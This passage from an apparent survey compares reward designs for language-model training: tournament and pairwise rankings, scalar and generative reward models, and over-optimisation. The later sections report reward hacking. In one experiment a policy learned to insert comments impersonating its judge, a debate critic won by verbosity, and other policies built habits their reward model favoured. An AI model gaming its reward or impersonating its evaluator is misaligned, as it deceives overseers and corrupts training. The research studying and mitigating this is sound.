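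Repeated knockout tournaments score answers differently from win shares over all pairs, even with a judge that never errs. With such a judge, the best of eight answers earns 3 points in every tournament. Over all possible draws, the second-best averages 1.43, the third 1.00 and the fourth 0.69. If all eight answers have the right format, the advantages of these four are 2.32, 0.61, 0.14 and −0.21, compared with 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 under win shares. Knockouts therefore put much more weight on the top answer and discourage the fourth-best, which could change what the policy learns even if both methods rank the answers in the same order.

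The next table gives the results on Deep Research Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 tournaments | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
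| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |

After one epoch, three tournaments scored 6 points higher than all pairs with 25% fewer calls. Adding a fourth tournament removed that lead, even though more repeats should make the ranking more accurate. After the second epoch, the policy trained with three tournaments got worse and fell behind all pairs, while four tournaments gave the best score in the table. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best setting depends on the stage of training. But each result comes from a single training run, so much of the variation could be chance.

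They also tried heats of four with two winners each, which take only three calls per tournament, though each call covers twice as many answers. The scores were just as uneven, ranging from 41.17 after one epoch to 55.09 after two, both with eight tournaments. Across all ten tournament settings, the average was 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, each only about a point above comparing all pairs. The 6-point lead comes from the best of the ten settings, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

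Another reason for doubt is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both judged the tournaments and graded the finished policies. Yang and colleagues therefore had a Qwen3 model grade the policies from the end of the first epoch. Those trained with one to four tournaments scored between 38.64 and 43.06, and the all-pairs policy scored 35.50. Tournaments still beat all pairs under the new grader, but the ranking of the settings changed, with four tournaments now first. On a medical benchmark, HealthBench-Professional, only one of four tournament settings beat all pairs, by less than a point.

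### Waiting for the last answer

The number of judge calls can be a poor guide to how long a schedule takes. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training took 11.5 hours on average with pointwise rewards and 59.7 hours with one tournament per prompt, though the tournament used one call fewer than simple pointwise scoring. Each further tournament added only three to five hours, so most of the extra time didn't come from the number of calls. It probably came partly from waiting. A pointwise judge can grade an answer as soon as the policy finishes it, but the draw for a knockout tournament has to wait for the slowest answer, and each round depends on the one before.

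All pairs took 88.6 hours, compared with 73.1 for four tournaments, although both used 28 calls per prompt.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces the wait by comparing answers as they arrive. It compares each new answer with the current best, median and worst in the group, so 16 answers need at most 48 comparisons instead of 120. Because answers are compared with different sets of other answers, the system fits Bradley–Terry scores, scaled from 0 to 1, instead of using win shares.

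A fixed anchor avoids the wait altogether, since answers don't have to be compared with each other. This is useful when judging is slow. Xie and colleagues' evaluations took about four minutes on average and up to 30, so they let other answers and updates go ahead while evaluations were running.

### Learning more from each comparison

ArenaRL gives every step of an answer the same advantage, so a pointless search in a winning answer gets as much credit as the discovery that won the comparison. ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's seeded tournament, but after each comparison the judge also identifies the steps that did most to win it, such as finding a decisive fact or correcting a bad plan.

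ArenaFlow adds credit for the named steps:

$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\,g_i^k$$

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i from its tournament rank, and g is the credit for step k, from 0 to 1. The credit is larger when the judge named the step in a later round, where the opponents are stronger. The step with the most credit in an answer has g = 1, so its advantage doubles. Steps in answers with negative advantages get no adjustment.

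Suppose an answer wins a tournament of 16, which gives it an advantage of 1.63. Suppose also that each of the four rounds m has a weight proportional to e^(m/4). A step that the judge named in every round then gets an advantage of 3.25. A step named only in the final gets 2.20, one named only in the first round gets 1.90, and one never named keeps 1.63.

The judge also writes reusable strategies, called skills. ArenaFlow stores them, drops those that prove unhelpful and adds three relevant ones to the policy's prompt on later tasks. When both systems trained without the initial fine-tuning, ArenaFlow scored 55.4 on Open-Travel and ArenaRL scored 35.9. Removing the step credit lowered ArenaFlow's score to 48.6, and removing the stored skills lowered it to 41.2. More of the gain therefore came from the skills than from step credit, and the skills are not part of the reward but change what the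 policy reads before it answers.

The additional judgements add few judge calls. For the same eight prompts, ArenaFlow made 248 calls and ArenaRL made 240, though ArenaFlow used 30% more tokens. The judgements are also reasonably accurate. Three human experts labelled the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. Of the steps the judge named, 82.4% were among theirs, and it found 76.8% of the steps they had marked.

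ArenaFlow's training judge, Qwen3-Max, was again one of the two graders. This probably doesn't explain the result, because a policy trained with GPT-5 as the judge scored slightly higher, at 56.8, and GPT-5 graded none of the tests.

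## Which design trains the better language model?

The closest thing to a controlled test favours ranking. In their work on RRC, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same human comparisons of answers, then used each to train a copy of the same policy. Only the generative model compared the policy's new answers when scoring them, and the policies trained on its rankings did better.

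### One policy, two reward models

Both reward models started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from the 40,500 preference examples in HelpSteer3, a public dataset. The policy started as the same model and was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples, then trained with GRPO on 7,500 open-ended prompts. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, reasoning before each answer.

Wang and colleagues turned the generative model's verdicts into rewards in three ways. The first uses the probability that a new answer beats one reference answer, which the current policy generates by always choosing the most probable token. The second counts an answer's wins against the other seven in its group. The third counts its wins against eight anchor answers from a fixed policy. Some runs also used eight votes from the generative model on each pair.

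| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Win count | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Win count, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
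| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

The first two benchmarks measure the policy's win rate against answers from an older version of GPT-4, corrected for length. MATH-500 measures the percentage of mathematics problems it solves.

Training with the scalar model improved the policy and beat DPO, which scored 29.8 on AlpacaEval 2 after learning from the same preferences. But the policy trained with the best ranking reward scored 8.1 points higher on that benchmark than the one trained with the scalar model, and it solved 33 more of the 500 mathematics problems.

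Scalar training also lowered the policy's score on MMLU-Redux, the test of knowledge, from 55.4 to 52.7. Training with win counts left it nearly unchanged at 55.1.

Ranking also trained better policies when the reward models were smaller and when the policy answered without reasoning first. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the scalar model scored 30.5 on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained with win counts scored 36.4, which is higher than the score with the 8-billion-parameter scalar model. When the policy answered without reasoning first, it scored 30.1 with the 8-billion-parameter scalar model and 35.2 with anchors. Voting didn't raise the anchors' score in that setting.

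### How much of the lead comes from ranking?

The 8.1-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 comes from three changes. Replacing the scalar score with a verdict probability added 2.6 points, replacing the probability with wins against anchors added 3.6, and voting added 1.9. On MATH-500, the first change lowered the score by 0.8 points, and the other two raised it by 6.6 and 0.8, so nearly all of the gain on that benchmark came with the anchors.

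The first change altered the training data as well as the output format. HelpSteer3 includes people's written feedback on the answers, and the generative model learned to write such reasons before its verdict, while the scalar model was trained only on which answer people preferred. A generative variant that gave its verdict without reasoning still scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, so reasoning at scoring time contributed little to the generative model's lead over the scalar model.

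The second change also required more computation. Computing the verdict probability takes one comparison per answer, or eight for the group, while counting wins takes 28 and using eight anchors takes 64. Wang and colleagues therefore used the 3-billion-parameter models to test the probability method with as many judge calls as ranking.

| Reward, 3-billion-parameter judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
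|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability, one call per answer | 31.4 | 44.8 |
| Verdict probability, extra calls with majority voting | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| Win count | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 46.4 |

Win counts led verdict probability by 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, and extra calls closed 1.4 points of that gap. The rest probably reflects the choice of opponents. Repeating a comparison with one reference answer reduces the judge's random errors, but it can't separate two answers that both clearly beat the reference. On MATH-500, win counts still led by only 0.4 points, or two problems.

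The researchers did not train a policy on ranks computed from the scalar model's scores. That test would have separated the effect of ranking from the effect of a generative judge. *GOPO* makes this comparison with a different reward model and policy. Its rank-based policy earned a higher average reward than the GRPO policy throughout training, on both training and validation prompts. However, the same reward model trained the policies and measured the improvement, so a higher reward does not necessarily mean better answers.

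The case for ranking scalar scores also tends to be overstated. In a Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the raw numbers have no inherent meaning because the reward model learned only from comparisons. Even if so, the differences between them are meaningful, though they may be badly estimated.

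The scalar model in this test was also far from the strongest available. Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from 26 million pairs, more than 600 times as many as the 40,500 examples used here. Because the test held the training data fixed, it can't show whether a generative judge trained on the smaller set would train a better policy than a scalar model trained on millions of pairs.

### Graders, sample sizes and costs

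The researchers graded the chat benchmarks with language models, using GPT-4o in place of the usual judge and GPT-5 as the final evaluator. They saved the policy every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on 500 validation prompts, graded by GPT-4o under the AlpacaEval 2 rules. A policy trained by a language-model judge may learn to write answers that other language models rate highly, which could favour the generative design.

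Two other results make this less likely to explain the whole lead. On WildBench, where the grader scores one answer at a time, the scalar model scored 49.8 and win counts scored 56.6. The second result is on MATH-500, where answers are either right or wrong.

With 805 prompts, each AlpacaEval 2 score has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. The best ranking reward's lead over the scalar model is much larger than that, but the 0.7-point gap between win counts and anchors could easily be due to chance. The tables give one result per setting, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training.

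Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about how the number of comparisons among m answers grows. They say it grows in proportion to m log m, but they also call it quadratic and give the correct count, m(m − 1)/2. They recommend anchors as the method that needs less computation, which is true only when there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 anchors. For eight answers that means three anchors or fewer, and the main experiments used eight anchors.

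Training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 with win counts, although anchors needed more than twice as many calls. With eight votes, anchors still finished sooner, despite needing 512 calls per prompt to win counts' 28. Fixed anchors reduce waiting, but that saving seems too small to offset 18 times as many calls. Training time is therefore a poor guide to what another developer would pay.

More anchors and more votes improved the policy, with diminishing returns. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and 256 gave no further gain or made the policy slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to keep so many anchors different from one another.

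### Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy

Before building RRC, Wang and colleagues noticed that their generative model was much better than the scalar model at picking the better of two answers. But when they used the generative model's verdict probabilities as rewards, the resulting policy was only slightly better than the one trained with the scalar model. Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and training results among scalar models when they tested *RewardBench 2*.

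The first test in *RewardBench 2* was best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and 113 reward models each chose the best answer. The reward models' accuracy on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

They then trained the same language model by PPO 17 times, each time with a different scalar reward model. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows eight of the 17 runs. The two result columns average different benchmarks, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

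| Reward model started as | Preference data | *RewardBench 2* | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
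| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The accuracy of the reward model mattered up to a point. Very inaccurate reward models, including some deliberately trained on reversed labels, produced poor policies. But nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A version of Tulu trained by DPO, a simpler method, on the same kind of data reached 60.3, so even the best of these policies was barely better.

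The most accurate reward model in the table was the best at choosing answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.4 points. It started from Llama Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so a reward model can be a poor match even for a policy with the same base model. Lower KL penalties didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's family rather than download the model itself.

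In the main RRC test, the policy and both reward models started from the same language model, so this mismatch should not have favoured either design. Wang and colleagues also trained a Qwen policy with their 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models. The scalar model raised the Qwen policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the Llama policy. Win counts raised it by 6.1 points, compared with 9.0. Both designs helped the Qwen policy less, but ranking's lead over the scalar model shrank only from 5.9 points to 5.4.

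The correlation with best-of-n results also depends on the benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict individual users' preferences, compared three such benchmarks. The benchmarks' rankings of reward models correlated only weakly with best-of-n results (0.09 to 0.26) and PPO results (0.03 to 0.37).

### Scores that barely vary

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason for the gap. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. They measure this by the variance of the rewards over the answers that the policy is likely to write:

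$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\right]$$

Here r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt. The policy update multiplies each answer's direction by r − r̄, so the update is small when all the likely answers have nearly the same reward.

Suppose a reward model assigns rewards of 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03 to answers A, B, C and D to the question about the sky. The order is right, but each reward changes the policy only a thirtieth as much as it would if the rewards were 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9. Larger training steps could compensate if every reward were this small. Compensating is harder when the reward model separates some answers widely but gives almost equal scores to the ones this policy writes.

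Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$T \ge c \cdot \text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training, and c depends on other features of the setup. In the example, the variance is 900 times smaller for the first set of rewards, so the minimum time is about ten times longer. The paper also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one trains it quickly, though the proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

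Experiments on real language models tested the theory, using ArmoRM as a stand-in for true human preference. Five reward models were trained on ArmoRM's choices, and a sixth was made by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance after normalisation was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with the sixth model than with the less accurate ones. In the first two epochs, training on some of those five models raised the true reward even faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

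After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

Accuracy mattered more in longer training. With less accurate reward models, the true reward stopped improving sooner and could then fall even as the reward models' own scores kept rising. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own reward the most, but its low accuracy kept the true reward from rising as much.

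For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, even if it gives different answers nearly the same score. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy is a better predictor of how well a reward model selects answers than of how well it trains a language model.

### Do rank rewards solve the problem?

A strict ranking always spreads the rewards. For eight answers with win shares from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.107, however much or little the answers differ. Ranking the scores of the sixth model above would restore the missing gaps between them without changing their order.

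But much of this benefit disappears with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03 therefore produce the same advantages as a strict ranking. Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They argue that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but small gaps between rewards in a group can't slow GRPO the way the example suggests. Since the RRC experiments used GRPO, greater variance alone doesn't explain why ranking did better.

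Nor is all the variance in rank rewards useful. A judge that picks winners by coin flip still produces different win shares, but on average no answer does better than another, so the policy learns nothing. If the judge picks the better answer in each pair with probability p, and its errors are independent, an answer's expected win share is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,w_i^{\text{true}}$$

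The variance of these expected shares is (2p − 1)² times the variance under a perfect judge. That is 64% of it when p is 0.9, 25% when p is 0.75 and zero when p is 0.5. Razin and colleagues' best trained reward model ordered 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, and a judge with that accuracy would keep only 10% of the variance. So with rank rewards, the judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers determines how much useful variance there is.

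Accuracy on other models' answers may be a poor substitute for accuracy on the policy's own answers. One of the reward models in the experiment was right on 76% of pairs from a public dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The formula also assumes that errors are random. A judge that consistently scores longer answers higher would produce plenty of variance in its scores, but it would train the policy to write longer answers.

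### Other comparisons and what laboratories use

Few published experiments train the same language model with both designs. *SHE* (2025) did so for a model that judges whether products match a shopper's search. On about 13,000 examples, the model scored 77.04 without either reward model, 77.31 with a scalar one and 77.66 with a generative one. The difference between the two designs is no larger than the likely sampling error, and the task is much narrower than writing open-ended answers.

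Tests of accuracy give mixed results. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found that scalar models were more accurate than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved substantially from 7 to 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. This suggests that the RRC result could depend on model size, although the models they compared learned from different data, and they did not test policy training.

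Written reasoning doesn't always help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using online DPO, which trains a policy on the judge's preferences between the policy's new answers. Judges that gave only a verdict usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned first. Increasing the size of verdict-only judges kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy, even when the judges were larger than the policy. Some judges trained better policies partway through their own training than at the end.

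Several companies now compare answers at scoring time, but few report using win counts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a generative judge that compares each answer with the next in a circle, so 16 answers need 16 comparisons. The judge scores both answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks them. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a judge with 235 billion parameters and compared all pairs to get a better training signal.

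Other companies compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, bases the reward on a reasoning judge's confidence that an answer beats the reference. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, uses a simpler rule that gives an answer 1 if the judge considers it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. These reports show that comparative judges work in large training runs, but the systems differ too much to show which reward is best.

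Scalar reward models are also still used. Meta trains its chatbot characters with one, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used another, Skywork-Reward-V2, to train Qwen3 policies with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

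## Which design is easier to exploit?

Neither design is consistently harder to exploit. Ranking answers at scoring time limits what a policy can gain from one inflated score, but it passes the judge's biases on to the policy. An experiment with an image generator favours ranking, and one with mathematics problems goes against it.

### When a higher reward means worse answers

A reward model matches human preferences only approximately. Early in training, answers with higher scores are usually better, so quality rises with the reward. Later, the policy finds more and more answers that the reward model overrates, and the reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. This is called over-optimisation.

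Tracing this curve with human judges is expensive because every point needs many new labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each of these models, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

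They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the gold score, R, which starts at 0:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to 0 when d is 5. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

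Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, as stopping early would, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their PPO settings. Stopping at the right moment is hard in practice, since a developer who relies on human preferences has no gold model to find when the score peaks.

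Random errors alone would not produce the fall. If true quality and the reward model's errors follow independent bell curves, the share of a score advantage that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If answer quality and scoring error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Higher-scoring answers are therefore still better on average. For quality to fall as scores rise, the errors must take another form, such as a bias toward a harmful style that adds more to the score than the harm subtracts.

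The same curve describes training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons as training labels and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

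$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scalar reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. More labels let a developer train the policy further, but the benefit grows slowly, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 12%. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further adds risk without adding achievable gain.

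The upper limit in the proof holds no matter how a developer turns the comparisons into a reward, so it also applies to systems that rank answers first. But the proof assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality, and a judge built from a language model also has information from its earlier training.

### Several reward models at once

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the lowest. If four models give an answer about 2 and a fifth gives it −0.5, the answer gets −0.5, so a policy gains nothing from a trick that raises only some of the models' scores. Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024) that ensembles reduce overoptimization.

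They don't remove it, because models trained in similar ways make similar mistakes. If all five overrate long answers, the lowest score also rises with length. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that reached this conclusion.

### The same scores, with and without ranking

The best evidence that ranking reduces exploitation comes from *Pref-GRPO*, in which Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev. When they used scores from the reward model UnifiedReward, the scores rose throughout training while the images became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, HPSv2, colours became oversaturated and quality began to collapse around step 160.

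The researchers then kept UnifiedReward and changed only how they converted its scores into rewards. The model still scored each of the eight images for a prompt separately, but the system then compared the scores in pairs and used the share of comparisons each image won as its reward. Since the same model scored the images in the same way in both runs, a better judge can't explain the difference. The policy now learned from the order of the scores instead of the gaps between them.

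In the published examples, the images darkened much less. The table shows how well the images matched their prompts on two benchmarks.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win share from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win share from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The conversion added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came from switching to a different model that compares two images directly. The conversion also raised a separate aesthetic score only slightly, from 6.31 to 6.35. Wang and colleagues call the relative objective the key stabilising factor, but their evidence is mostly a set of example images, and they report one result per setting.

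### A pairwise reward that failed faster

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the opposite at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI system instead of a person.) They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure what was happening, not to compute the training reward.

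In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of eight votes that favoured the solution. During training, this reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another reviewer, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

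Kenton and colleagues hoped that a comparison would be harder to manipulate, because seeing a correct solution might help the judge reject a wrong one. They showed the judge two solutions at a time and gave the preferred one a reward of 1 and the other 0. The policy exploited this reward faster than a baseline with the same number of judgements. They attribute this to the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness.

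This was a preliminary experiment. It held back no problems for testing, and the researchers did not study the resulting solutions in detail.

### What differed between the two experiments

Wang and colleagues changed how the system converted scores. Kenton and colleagues instead changed the question they asked the judge, from "Is this correct?" to "Which is better?". Their baseline reward was also already limited to values between 0 and 1, so it had no extreme scores for a ranking to reduce.

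The new question also removed an absolute standard. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong solutions and the judge classifies all of them as wrong. The baseline gives each a 0, so under GRPO the policy learns nothing from the group. A pairwise reward still gives 1 to one solution in every pair, so the policy learns to imitate whichever wrong solutions the judge ranks highest.

Such pairs are common. If a policy solves 65% of problems and its attempts are independent, two attempts at the same problem are both right or both wrong about 55% of the time. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the true share is probably higher. In all these pairs, something other than the correctness of the final answer decides the winner.

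The two results are compatible because ranking can help when the reward model's scores are badly spaced, while comparing answers can hurt when a task has a right answer that the judge could check directly. Ranking the mathematics solutions by the baseline's own vote shares would show whether the harm came from converting scores to ranks or from asking the judge to compare solutions. Neither experiment covers open-ended writing, where developers most often need a reward model.

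### What ranking limits and what it leaves

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that end with a compliment to the user. At first, only one answer in a group of eight does this. Ranking lowers that answer's highest possible advantage from 2.65 to 1.53, so the policy learns the habit more slowly.

Later, four of the eight answers end with a compliment. If those four all get the same high score and the rest all get the same low one, each of the four has an advantage of 1. In a ranking, they take the top four places and their advantages average 0.87. Ranking therefore reduces the push towards the trick by 42% when the trick is rare, but by only 13% once half the answers use it. It never reverses the push, because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

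Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. In *Pref-GRPO*, reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result with UnifiedReward scores. Random reversals favour no particular kind of image, so they give the policy nothing to exploit. But a judge that prefers long answers errs in the same direction every time. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove this bias, because the judge still prefers the longer answer after the swap.

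Win shares also hide a general decline. When a judge compares every pair in a group of G answers, it awards G(G − 1)/2 wins, so the average win share is always

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i = \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{G(G-1)/2}{G-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

In a system that ranks answers first, the rewards don't change if every answer gets worse by the same amount, so the average reward stays flat whether the policy is improving or deteriorating. The average of a scalar reward does move, but it rises during over-optimisation, which is falsely reassuring.

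Comparing answers with fixed anchors gives an average that can fall, as long as the judge still ranks the better answer higher. Both designs need a check outside the reward, such as the second, pairwise model that Nie and colleagues use.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a scalar reward model and add penalties for the habits it encourages. Their system, Dynalize, works in a cycle:

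1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It writes at most one new penalty, with a description of the habit.
3. A smaller judge checks every new answer against all the active penalties.
4. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

Each penalty an answer triggers costs it half a point:

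$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

An answer that scores 2.0 and triggers two penalties gets a reward of 1.0. The reward model still scores quality, but it is now one part of a modular system.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on two tasks, writing replies as a clinical counsellor and writing short stories. The table gives scores on a separate benchmark for each task.

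| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

On both tasks, the policy trained without penalties finished with the higher reward and the lower benchmark score. GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. When Kimi K3 graded it instead, Dynalize's final lead was slightly larger (4.06 to 3.54).

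Without penalties, individual habits came to dominate the policy's output. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also developed in the reasoning that the policy wrote before its stories, although the reward model did not score that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

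Opening one reply with "Okay" does no harm, so a reward model that reads a single reply has little basis for penalizing it. A pairwise judge can't use the opening to choose between two answers if both share it. The model that writes the penalties can detect the repetition because it reads answers to 16 different prompts together.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on its original set of about 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that contrasted good replies with replies showing the known habits. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on it alone again got worse as its reward rose, mostly through new habits. Training the reward model on whole conversations, so that its input included the policy's earlier replies, didn't prevent the decline either.

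Dynalize can penalise a habit only after the habit appears, and its judge has to read every answer, which adds computation. The experiments also trained each policy on only one task.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate for systems that already rely on a judge. A second copy of the policy criticises each solution before the judge votes, and it earns more reward when the judge rejects the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But debate also created a new way to exploit the judge: without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped its criticisms at 50 to 150 words.

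### When adding rewards together causes the drift

Training on two rewards at once can also teach the policy unwanted behavior, even when both measure something useful. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens.

| Reward | Solved within four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
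| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 90%, brevity 10% | 21.3% | 9 |
| Reward only if correct and brief | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

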